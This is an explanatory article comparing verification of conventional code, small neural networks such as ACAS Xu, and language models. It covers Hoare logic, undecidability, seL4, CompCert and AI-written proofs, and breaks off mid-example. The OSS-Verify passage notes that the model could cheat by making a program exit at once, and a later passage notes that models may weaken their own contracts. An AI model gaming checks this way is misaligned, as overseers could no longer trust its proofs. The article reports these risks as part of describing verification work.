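# How verifiability differs between conventional code, narrow learned models and general language models

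## What a claim of verification says

Verifying a system means establishing that it has a stated property over a stated range of inputs. Engineers verify computer programs in several ways, from running tests to writing mathematical proofs. Machine learning produces systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down as instructions, and how much anyone can establish about them depends heavily on the kind of system.

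*Conventional code* is a program whose behaviour follows from explicit instructions in a language with a defined meaning, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A *narrow learned model* performs one task, with a fixed form of input and output, using numbers that a training procedure fitted to data. A *general language model*, the kind behind today's chatbots, is a large model trained on text and often other data. It accepts open-ended requests and generates its answer one small piece at a time.

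### One task, three systems

Researchers have tried all three kinds of system for keeping aircraft apart. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre is necessary), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could steer the aircraft towards the intruder.

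*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the original form of the system, which is a lookup program. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The program rounds the encounter to the nearest point on a grid, looks up the score that the designers computed in advance for each advisory at that point, and issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each previous advisory has its own table, with 10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 39 grid points (just under 90 million), which takes up 944 megabytes.

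That is too much for current avionics, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate the table, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains. The version that researchers usually study is an array of 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers in and gives five scores out, one per advisory, and the lowest score wins. In between lie six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Working out the scores from the inputs is a *forward pass*. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a column of biases, and replaces any negative result with zero:

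V_i = max(0, W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

The entries of W and B are the network's *parameters*. Each of these networks has 13,305 of them, and training sets them all.

A language model can take the encounter as a description in words. In a study close to this task, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, gave Qwen-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, a written account of a small drone's situation and its nearest intruders. The model answered with one of three actions: accelerate, hold or decelerate. (These are changes of speed instead of turns, but the purpose is the same.)

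Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass takes in all the tokens so far and yields a score z_i for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

picks one token at random according to them, appends it to the text, and runs the next forward pass. The random pick is called *sampling*, and T is the *temperature*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. At temperature zero the software simply takes that token every time, so on paper no randomness remains.

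### The parts of a claim

The sentence "the collision avoidance network is verified" means very little as it stands. A usable claim has five parts.

One part of a claim of verification is the exact artefact it covers. A proof about a network holds for one set of weights and lapses if someone retrains the network. For a language model, the artefact includes more than the weights. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists what determines an output: the prompt, the random seed, the model's code and weights, the deployment (serving software, its build, the type of GPU and so on), a set of tuning values, and the other requests the server is handling at the same time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

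The property must be written as a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten specifications for the small networks. The third requires that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Another common specification is *local robustness*, which requires that the system's answer stay the same when a given input x changes by no more than a stated amount δ. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any one component of x.

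The *input domain* is the set of inputs the claim covers. For the head-on property, Katz and colleagues define it as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an intruder within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second.

Claims also differ in strength. Some hold for all inputs in the domain. Some are *statistical guarantees*, which bound the failure rate, with stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Some cover only one output, as when a separate program simulates the turn just advised and confirms that the two aircraft stay apart. A method that aims to cover all inputs is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

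The last part is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the result to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the specification, the model of the machine and its surroundings, and the software that checks the proof. That software is often a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq, in which people or programs write proofs and a small core checks each step.

Filled in for the three systems, the claims look like this:

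| | Lookup program | Small networks | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artefact | The five advisory tables, in an exact compressed form | 42 of the 45 networks, with fixed weights | Qwen-Math-7B after further training, with its prompt format and serving set-up |
| Property | A head-on intruder never produces "clear of conflict" | The same | The answer matches the action that a fixed set of rules prescribes |
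| Input domain | Every grid point in the head-on region | Every point in the head-on region, on or off the grid | Prompts built from simulated drone traffic over Frisco, Texas |
| Strength | All inputs in the domain | All inputs in the domain | A measured rate on held-out samples |
| Trusted base | The encoding of the property, the compression software | The encoding of the property, the solver and its rounded arithmetic | The rules, the simulator, the translation into words, the choice of samples |

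Boniol and colleagues checked the property for the lookup program by computing the set of grid points that lie in the region and carry the advisory "clear of conflict". The set is empty in all five tables. Katz and colleagues had a solver search each of the 42 networks for an input that breaks the property. All the searches finished without finding one, after just under eight hours of computing in total.

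The property is worded the same way for the network and the table, but the two results cover different points. The network result covers every real-valued point in the region. The table result covers only grid points, and an encounter just inside the region's edge could round to an unchecked grid point outside it. The language model's result is weaker than both, because a rate measured on simulator prompts supports conclusions about little beyond prompts generated the same way.

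### What verification is not

*Validation* means establishing that the specification is right for the purpose. NASA, the US space agency, puts the difference as two questions in its engineering guidance: "Was the end product realized right?" for verification, and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation.

The proof of the head-on property is valid, but it does not establish that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues list that as work still to do. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more cover 1,800 feet in under a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. If they are at the same height, an alert that first came inside the region the property covers would do little good.

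Validation can also go wrong in a way that further proof cannot fix. Another of the ten properties requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues proved it for a single network, which covers encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Boniol and colleagues then checked it on the tables and found that it fails where the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn. Someone who understands flying has to decide whether the error is in the tables or in the property.

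NASA counts testing as one method of verification, and notes that it produces data at discrete points. Under the stricter meaning of "establish" used here, a test establishes the property for the inputs the tester ran. If those inputs were a random sample, the test can also support a statistical guarantee. Testing proves the property only when it covers every possible input, as when Boniol and colleagues compared their generated program with every entry in the tables.

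*Certification* is an institutional act. NASA describes it as an audit in which an authority receives evidence from verification and other work as grounds for allowing a design to fly. An authority can certify a system on evidence well short of proof, or refuse one that comes with a proof of the wrong thing.

*Interpretability* is the ability to understand how a system's inner workings produce its behaviour. It helps with verification but is not required. Katz and colleagues, who call large neural networks incomprehensible to humans, proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks without explaining what any node in them does.

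*Reproducibility* means getting the same result from the same inputs. People confuse it with verifiability more often than they do the other terms here, and they usually call it determinism.

### Determinism

Code is easier to verify than AI, and a common explanation is that code is deterministic and AI is not. *WG-114*, the AI working group of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, says that AI systems, "unlike other avionics software", have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

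For the small networks this is a mistake. An ordinary program carries out a forward pass as a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so running it twice on the same machine gives the same scores. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He multiplies the same two large matrices on a GPU a thousand times and gets results that agree to the last bit.

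Some of the literature confuses a lack of determinism with sensitivity to small input changes. Boniol and colleagues write that neural networks lack "deterministic guarantees", but the problem they describe is that a small change in the input can flip the advisory. This sensitivity is a real concern, and local robustness is the property that addresses it, but a fully deterministic function can also be arbitrarily sensitive.

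Randomness does not rule out proof either. Randomised quicksort, a standard sorting method, chooses at random where to divide the list. These choices affect only the running time, and a proof shows that the method returns a correctly sorted list whatever they are.

With Freivalds's algorithm, even the answer can be wrong. The algorithm checks a claimed matrix product AB = C without redoing the multiplication, by drawing a vector r of random zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Suppose the claim is false, so that D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, the i-th entry of Dr takes different values for r_j = 0 and r_j = 1, so at most one of those values is zero. One round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^−k. These bounds hold for every A, B and C,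 with no assumption about which inputs are likely, because the only randomness is in the choice of r.

The common belief has the most support in the case of language models. Their sampling is random by design, although fixing the seed of the random number generator makes the sampling repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. More surprisingly, answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 a thousand times at that setting, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

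The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The order changes with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, because GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. People often also cite the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a GPU finish, but He argues that a language model's forward pass contains no operation where this matters. Tiny differences in the scores can change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. The server would return the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot see or control what everyone else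 is sending.

When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were identical. *Same Request, Different Answer* studies another source of variation, using requests sent one at a time so that their grouping cannot vary. Servers store their work on prompt openings they have already processed. Reusing that work changes how many tokens one forward pass handles, which can also change the order of addition.

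Reproducible answers used to take much longer to generate. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of its fix. In January 2026, *LLM-42* still described deterministic serving as largely confined to debugging and verification, and measured a 56% drop in a server's throughput when a single request in the batch required determinism. By November, most of the slowdown had gone. Xin and colleagues found that load alone changed a standard server's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They built a system that removes this dependence on the batch and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.

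A language model can now be deterministic at close to full speed. Engineers can therefore replay a failure, and an outsider can rerun a request to check that a provider used the model it claims to use. But determinism doesn't show whether the answers are right. A thousand identical biographies of Feynman can all contain the same error, and their agreement is no evidence about how the model would answer a slightly different prompt.

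Three other things better explain why the lookup program is easy to verify and the language model is hard. The first is structure that a proving tool can use. The program that Boniol and colleagues generated is about 1.5 million lines of C, which no person is going to read, but its form lets software check a property over a whole table at once. The small networks also have usable structure, because each node either passes its value on or outputs zero, and for any fixed pattern of these states the whole network is a linear function.

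It also matters whether anyone can state the property to be verified. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, contrast the task "solve x³ − x = 0", where substituting the answer back shows whether it is right, with requests in ordinary language. Their example is a user who wants the driving time from Venice to Paris, meaning the towns in California and Texas, and gets the flight time between the European cities. Air traffic control has this difficulty even when there is expert phrasing to compare against. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller on a real flight. Because two differently worded transmissions can mean the same thing, they scored the replies with several similarity measures, another language model as judge, and a human expert to check the judge, none of which is a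 specification in the sense that the head-on property is.

Finally, the domain needs a boundary that someone can write down. The head-on region for the networks contains infinitely many points, but five inequalities describe it, so size is not the obstacle. For a language model, the corresponding domain would be every prompt that describes a head-on encounter, in any wording, and nobody has a formula for that set. Sharifi and colleagues restore a boundary by building all their prompts from simulator data in one consistent format. Within that format, one could state a property much like the head-on one. Proving it for a model with seven billion parameters would be harder, and the claim would no longer apply once a pilot typed a sentence of their own.

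## What can be proved about conventional code

The five ACAS Xu tables together hold about 450 million grid points, few enough for software to check every one. Most programs have far larger input domains. A routine that finds the largest of a hundred 64-bit numbers has 2^6400 possible inputs, and one that accepts a list of any length has infinitely many. Programmers can still prove how such routines behave on every input by reasoning about the instructions with symbols in place of particular values.

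### How a proof covers every input

The standard method dates from 1969, when the computer scientist Tony Hoare published *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Programmers now usually write its basic statement as

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program. P is the *precondition*, which must be true before C runs. Q is the *postcondition*, which will then be true afterwards, provided that C finishes. Together they make up the *contract* of C.

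Take a program that finds the largest element m of an array a with n elements:

```
m = a[0];
i = 1;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The precondition is n ≥ 1, since an empty array has no largest element. The postcondition has two parts: m ≥ a[k] for every k from 0 to n−1, and m = a[k] for at least one such k. Without the second part, a program that set m to the largest number the machine can store would satisfy the contract. (Strictly, the postcondition should also require that the array stay unchanged. Otherwise the program could fill it with zeros and return zero.)

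The loop is the hard part, because the number of passes depends on n. Hoare's method deals with it through a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is

I: 1 ≤ i ≤ n, and m is the largest of a[0], …, a[i−1].

In other words, m is the right answer for the part of the array the loop has processed so far.

- At the start, i = 1 and m = a[0]. The largest of the single element a[0] is a[0] itself, and 1 ≤ n by the precondition, so I holds.
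- Suppose I holds and i < n, so that the loop makes another pass. The "if" line leaves m equal to the larger of its old value and a[i], which makes it the largest of a[0], …, a[i]. Then i goes up by one. In terms of the new i, m is once more the largest of a[0], …, a[i−1], and i ≤ n because the old i was below n. So I still holds.
- The loop ends only when i < n is false. Since I includes i ≤ n, it follows that i = n. Putting n for i in the invariant gives the postcondition.

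Hoare's general rule for loops has the same form. If {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}, where B is the loop's condition and S is its body.

The second step covers infinitely many cases. It concerns a single pass, but i, n, m and the contents of a are all symbols, so it applies both to the first pass over three elements and to the millionth pass over a longer array.

The invariant also implies that the program never reads past the end of the array, because 1 ≤ i < n whenever the loop body runs. Out-of-bounds reads and writes are among the most common security holes in C programs. The invariant doesn't prove that the loop ends. For that, the programmer needs a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as n − i, which is a whole number, drops by one on each pass and never goes below zero.

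Real programming languages make proofs more complicated. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that counts the elements of a linked list by adding one to a counter c for each. The obvious contract sets no limit on the length of the list, and the proof fails at the line c = c + 1 because C does not define what happens when a signed integer exceeds its maximum. The contract needs another precondition, that the length of the list is no greater than the counter's maximum value.

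That repair creates work elsewhere, because a program must now establish that the list is short enough before calling the counting function. Suppose the function that adds an element has a contract guaranteeing only that the result is a valid list. This is easy to prove, but it gives no information about the list's length, so the proof about the calling program fails. Li and colleagues replace it with a stronger guarantee, that the result is the old list with the new element at its head. Much of the work of verifying a large program is finding contracts that guarantee enough for the proofs that rely on them.

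### Tools for finding and checking proofs

People use software to verify large programs. A *model checker* checks whether a property holds in every state that a system can reach. If it finds a violation, it outputs the steps that lead there. A person has to supply the property and a model with a manageable number of states, which is difficult because each extra bit of memory can double the number. *Bounded model checking* limits the states to check by considering only a fixed number of passes through each loop. With a bound of ten passes, the result for the program above covers arrays of up to eleven elements, but not longer ones.

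*SMT solvers* (satisfiability modulo theories) search for values that satisfy a logical formula, which can involve arithmetic, arrays and other theories. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes contracts and invariants next to the code, and Dafny turns them into formulas for a solver. For the second step of the array proof, the solver searches for values of a, n, i and m such that the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it. If it proves there are none, the step is correct. The programmer still has to come up with the invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that users often have to write assertions, loop invariants and the decreasing quantities that show a loop ends, and that most software developers have never encountered the logic these require. A solver can also run out of time on a true formula, and then a person has to work out which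 hint would help.

With a proof assistant, a person writes both the statement and the steps of its proof, mostly using commands called *tactics* that each carry out many small steps. The proof assistant's core, called the *kernel*, checks these steps. Proof assistants can handle almost any property a mathematician could state, including properties of whole compilers and operating systems, but until recently this took an enormous amount of expert labour.

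Even contracts alone are slow to write by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest to verify the Rust programming language's standard library, in which the number of hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. Engineers at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which finds every function it can handle and runs a model checker on it with symbolic inputs. If a function has no contract, this can rule out general faults such as invalid memory access, but it can't prove that the function returns the right result, because nobody has specified what that is.

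### What no verifier can do

Two theorems show that no software can determine, for every program and every property, whether the program has that property.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the *halting problem* has no general solution. No program H exists that, for every program p and every input x, finishes and correctly reports whether p finishes when run on x. If H existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p finishes when given its own text. D would loop forever if H reports that p finishes, and stop otherwise. When run on its own text, D would then finish exactly if it does not finish, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

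In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a *partial* function, which can lack a value for some inputs. Let S be a set of computable partial functions that contains at least one of them but not all. By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in S. S could be, for example, the set of all functions that sort every list correctly.

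The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution of the halting problem. Assume the function with no values is outside S. (If it is inside, the same argument works for the functions not in S.) Let q be a program whose function is in S. To find out whether a program p finishes on an input x, we construct a program r that takes an input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs q on y. If p finishes on x, r computes the same function as q, which is in S. If not, r never produces an output, so its function has no values and is outside S. Deciding whether r's function is in S would therefore also decide whether p finishes on x. A similar construction shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever crashes.

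Software verification is possible in principle despite these theorems, which rule out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. They still allow proofs about particular programs, such as the one for the array program. A practical verifier avoids the theorems by giving no answer for some programs, so it is sound but incomplete. Programmers can help by writing code that the tools can handle and rewriting it when a proof fails. Once someone has found a proof, checking it is mechanical and always finishes.

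In any fixed proof system that proves only true statements, some true properties of programs have no proof. If such a system could prove of every never-ending program that it never ends, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program ended or a proof turned up that it never would. The halting problem is unsolvable, so some programs run forever without a proof in that system that they do. Useful programs are seldom like this, because the person who wrote a loop usually had a reason to think it would work, and a loop invariant is a precise version of that reason.

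The theorems apply only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so this is little help in practice.

### Programs written with proof in mind

For a long time, large programs had proofs only if their authors had planned for them from the start. The best known is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program may use and how programs communicate. A team in Australia completed the original proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They wrote an abstract specification of what every system call should do, and proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This implies that the kernel never overruns a buffer and that every system call finishes.

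That first proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors. Others showed that, in a suitably configured system, the specification prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. To make the proof easier, the team kept the kernel small, ran it mostly with interrupts switched off so that they had fewer orders of events to consider, and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about.

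Even so, the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the kernel's length as 8,700 lines of C and the proof's as 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines is about half a working day of verification per line.

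CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine-level instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote it and proved it correct in Rocq (then named Coq). Their theorem states that if CompCert translates any C program that never does anything C leaves undefined, the translation behaves only in ways that the definition of C allows for the original. The theorem does not cover speed or whether the original program does what its author wanted.

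Leroy and colleagues verified the CompCert compiler even though, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. They didn't need such an algorithm because CompCert builds the translation itself, in a series of small transformations. For each transformation, they proved that every step of the program before it corresponds to matching steps of the program after it. This proof doesn't depend on what the program is for. According to the Dafny article, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

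### From fuzz tests to theorems

Hardly any of the software in everyday use was written with a plan for proving it correct. Most C libraries have no formal specification, and their developers never thought about loop invariants. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem published OSS-Verify, a project that proves properties of libraries like these as they stand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the main result, that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

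OSS-Verify gets its specifications from *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test, often called a harness, is a short function that passes a string of bytes to a few of the library's functions. A program called a fuzzer runs it on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records every crash. Many open-source projects already maintain such tests for OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google. OSS-Verify aims to prove that a test will never crash, whereas a fuzzer can only show that it hasn't crashed so far.

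Lim and colleagues, who are critics of OSS-Verify, describe how it works. It first compiles the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds checks that crash the program whenever it makes an invalid memory access or does certain other things that C leaves undefined. OSS-Verify then combines the program with a formal description of how RISC-V processors and Linux processes behave, and generates the theorem without anyone writing any part of it for the individual library. The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each input, it requires the program to exit normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places things in memory.

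Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The principle is the same as for the array program, except that invariants now describe the contents of registers and memory addresses instead of named variables. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, OSS-Verify generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that theorem. Claude could easily cheat by making the program exit immediately, because it would then never crash. The developers therefore penalise patches, give extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log and audit every change.

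The project covered 239 fuzz tests in the 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines of Rocq, a figure from the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof size of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

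Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs along the way, in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues note that some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large, because they need to run very many inputs and so keep most of them small. A proof that treats the input's length as a symbol covers both long and short inputs.

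Never crashing is a modest property, but some fuzz tests check for more. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that this test never fails proves that compression loses no data, at least for the settings the test uses. OSS-Verify also went beyond fuzz tests in places. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code conforms to the published standard for the format.

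In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python implementation. CPython is a large C program with no official formal definition, so such a proof has to rely on someone's written description of what CPython does. The researchers also compared the interpreter with CPython directly by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the rest as known edge cases. In the terms used earlier, the proof is verification and the random comparison is a form of validation.

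The guarantees have limits, most of which Anthropic states. They apply only to programs that run on a single thread, contain all their own library code and have a fixed memory budget. They depend on the models of RISC-V and Linux, and they cover only the library calls that each fuzz test makes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, as well as proofs for targets that needed no changes. Lim and colleagues say that verification must use fewer tokens before it becomes routine, and suggest reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

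A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not automatically carry over to the version that most servers and personal computers run. Most of these machines have x86 processors, which use a much more complicated instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering an entire run of an ordinary Linux program for 64-bit x86. Its developers believe it is the first such proof to be published. They too combined AI models with expert guidance. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, so programs verified this way do not need a theorem like CompCert's.

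### An independent attempt on a single library

OSS-Verify checks one general property across many libraries. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) studied a single library in more depth: liblzma, which does the compression for xz-utils, a package that much of the Linux world depends on. They verified the memory safety of parts of the decoder's C source code using VST, a Rocq toolkit built on CompCert's definition of C.

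People wrote and reviewed a model of what each function should compute, and a contract that required the C code to match it. AI agents, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the proofs but were not allowed to change the contracts. If an agent found a goal impossible to prove as stated, it had to report an exact correction and explain why the correction was true of the C code. A person then decided whether to accept the correction.

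The agents completed proofs for all 22 functions in the decoder part of the project. The largest function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines. No agent could read the whole proof at once, so they took turns, each leaving notes for the next, over 1,595 sessions and 70 days. Checking a single file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. The proofs show that each function makes no invalid memory access and that, if it finishes, its result matches the model. Both conclusions assume that the function's precondition holds and that the functions it calls satisfy their contracts.

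Unlike OSS-Verify, these proofs do not establish that the functions finish. They also leave out the code that reads the .xz file format and all the compression code. However, they cover any call that satisfies the contract and establish what the decoder computes, while OSS-Verify proves that a decoder does not crash in one particular test. The work turned up one fault, in which the code adds zero to a null pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another, both of which C leaves undefined.

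Not all existing code is suitable for this kind of proof. The team first considered other C programs, including the SQLite database and the Lua interpreter, but rejected them because they were too large or used features that VST doesn't support. Even in liblzma, they had to restructure the largest function, which jumped into the middle of a loop.

### What proof costs now

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would "totally change the economics of formal verification", because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many mistakes the model makes. Eleven months later, Keles judged in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI had already made formal verification mainstream.

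Proofs written by agents can be much longer, relative to the code, than proofs written by people. CompCert has eight lines of proof per line of code and seL4 has 23. The largest liblzma function has about 540, or 95 if its lines are counted after the preprocessor expands them. No team of people would have taken on a proof of that length for one function. When agents write the proof and a proof kernel checks it, nobody needs to read it, so its length matters mainly for the cost of computing.

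The seL4 proof took twenty person-years and covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, whereas OSS-Verify took a few weeks and most of its proofs cover only the absence of crashes in a fixed test. The difference in effort therefore doesn't show that the same kind of proof now takes hundreds of times less work. Accord, a system by Li and colleagues, is a better guide to what people still have to do. It has language models write both the contracts and the proofs. It proved memory safety for 259 C functions. In two of its seven cases, a data structure called a red-black tree and the digital signature scheme ML-DSA, it also proved that the functions compute the right results. People spent between ten minutes and eight hours on each case, reviewing whether the contracts matched what the library was for.

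That review is now the bottleneck. Lim and colleagues argue that the main difficulty has moved from how to prove things to what to prove, and Keles sees the same shift in the questions people ask. A model that writes its own contract can make the proof easier by placing more requirements on the caller, and the kernel will still accept the proof. In one of Accord's cases, an implementation of the signature scheme SLH-DSA, the system wrote a contract that allowed calls only in a certain order. When the researchers reviewed that restriction, they found an out-of-bounds read in the library, which its maintainers have since fixed.

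## What can be proved about narrow learned models

The proof of the array program worked because someone knew what each variable was for, such as that m held the largest element so far. A neural network also has intermediate values, one per hidden node, but training set the weights that produce them, and nobody decided what any node should hold. A proof about an ACAS Xu network therefore has to work from the network's 13,305 numbers alone.

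In other respects a network is simpler than most programs. A forward pass always stops, so the halting problem and Rice's theorem don't prevent verification. Sound and complete methods exist for networks like those of ACAS Xu, but they take a long time to run.

Standard tools for code make little progress on such networks, so verifying them needed specialised methods. Katz and colleagues tested four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of them solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three.

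### The question a verifier answers

A *rectified linear unit*, or *ReLU*, replaces a node's negative results with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A node is *active* when z is positive and *inactive* otherwise.

A property of a network usually has the form "every input in X yields an output in Y", where X is a region of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside Y. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. For the head-on property of ACAS Xu, X is the region that the five inequalities describe, and Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

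Nobody can write inequalities that describe all pictures of a cat, so for image classifiers researchers mostly prove local robustness. X then contains every image that differs from one labelled image x̂ by at most δ in each pixel value, and Y contains every list of scores in which the correct label has the highest score. For networks that output a quantity instead of a label, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the output may change by at most a second stated amount.

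A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many images, but all of them are near x̂. Proving robustness around a thousand test images takes a thousand proofs, and they do not cover the next image the camera takes. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image "cat" is robust. No useful classifier can be robust around every input, because the label has to change somewhere between images of cats and images of dogs. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more recent kind of property that allows for this by exempting inputs close to where the label changes.

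### A small example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1.

The task is to prove that y is at most 1.5. (A person can see that y is just the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it never exceeds 1. With 300 nodes nobody could see anything of the kind.)

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each node in turn. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2.

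This bound is sound, because y is at most 2, but it is too loose to prove the property. The calculation treats the two nodes as independent, although x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be 1. A verifier that used only intervals would have to return "unknown", so the method is incomplete.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second node is inactive and the first is active, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
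- If x₁ < x₂, the first node is inactive and the second is active, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

The cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.5 holds.

Another remedy is a better bound. In a *linear relaxation*, straight lines above and below the ReLU take its place. If a node's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU stays on or below the line through its two end points:

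ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both nodes gives

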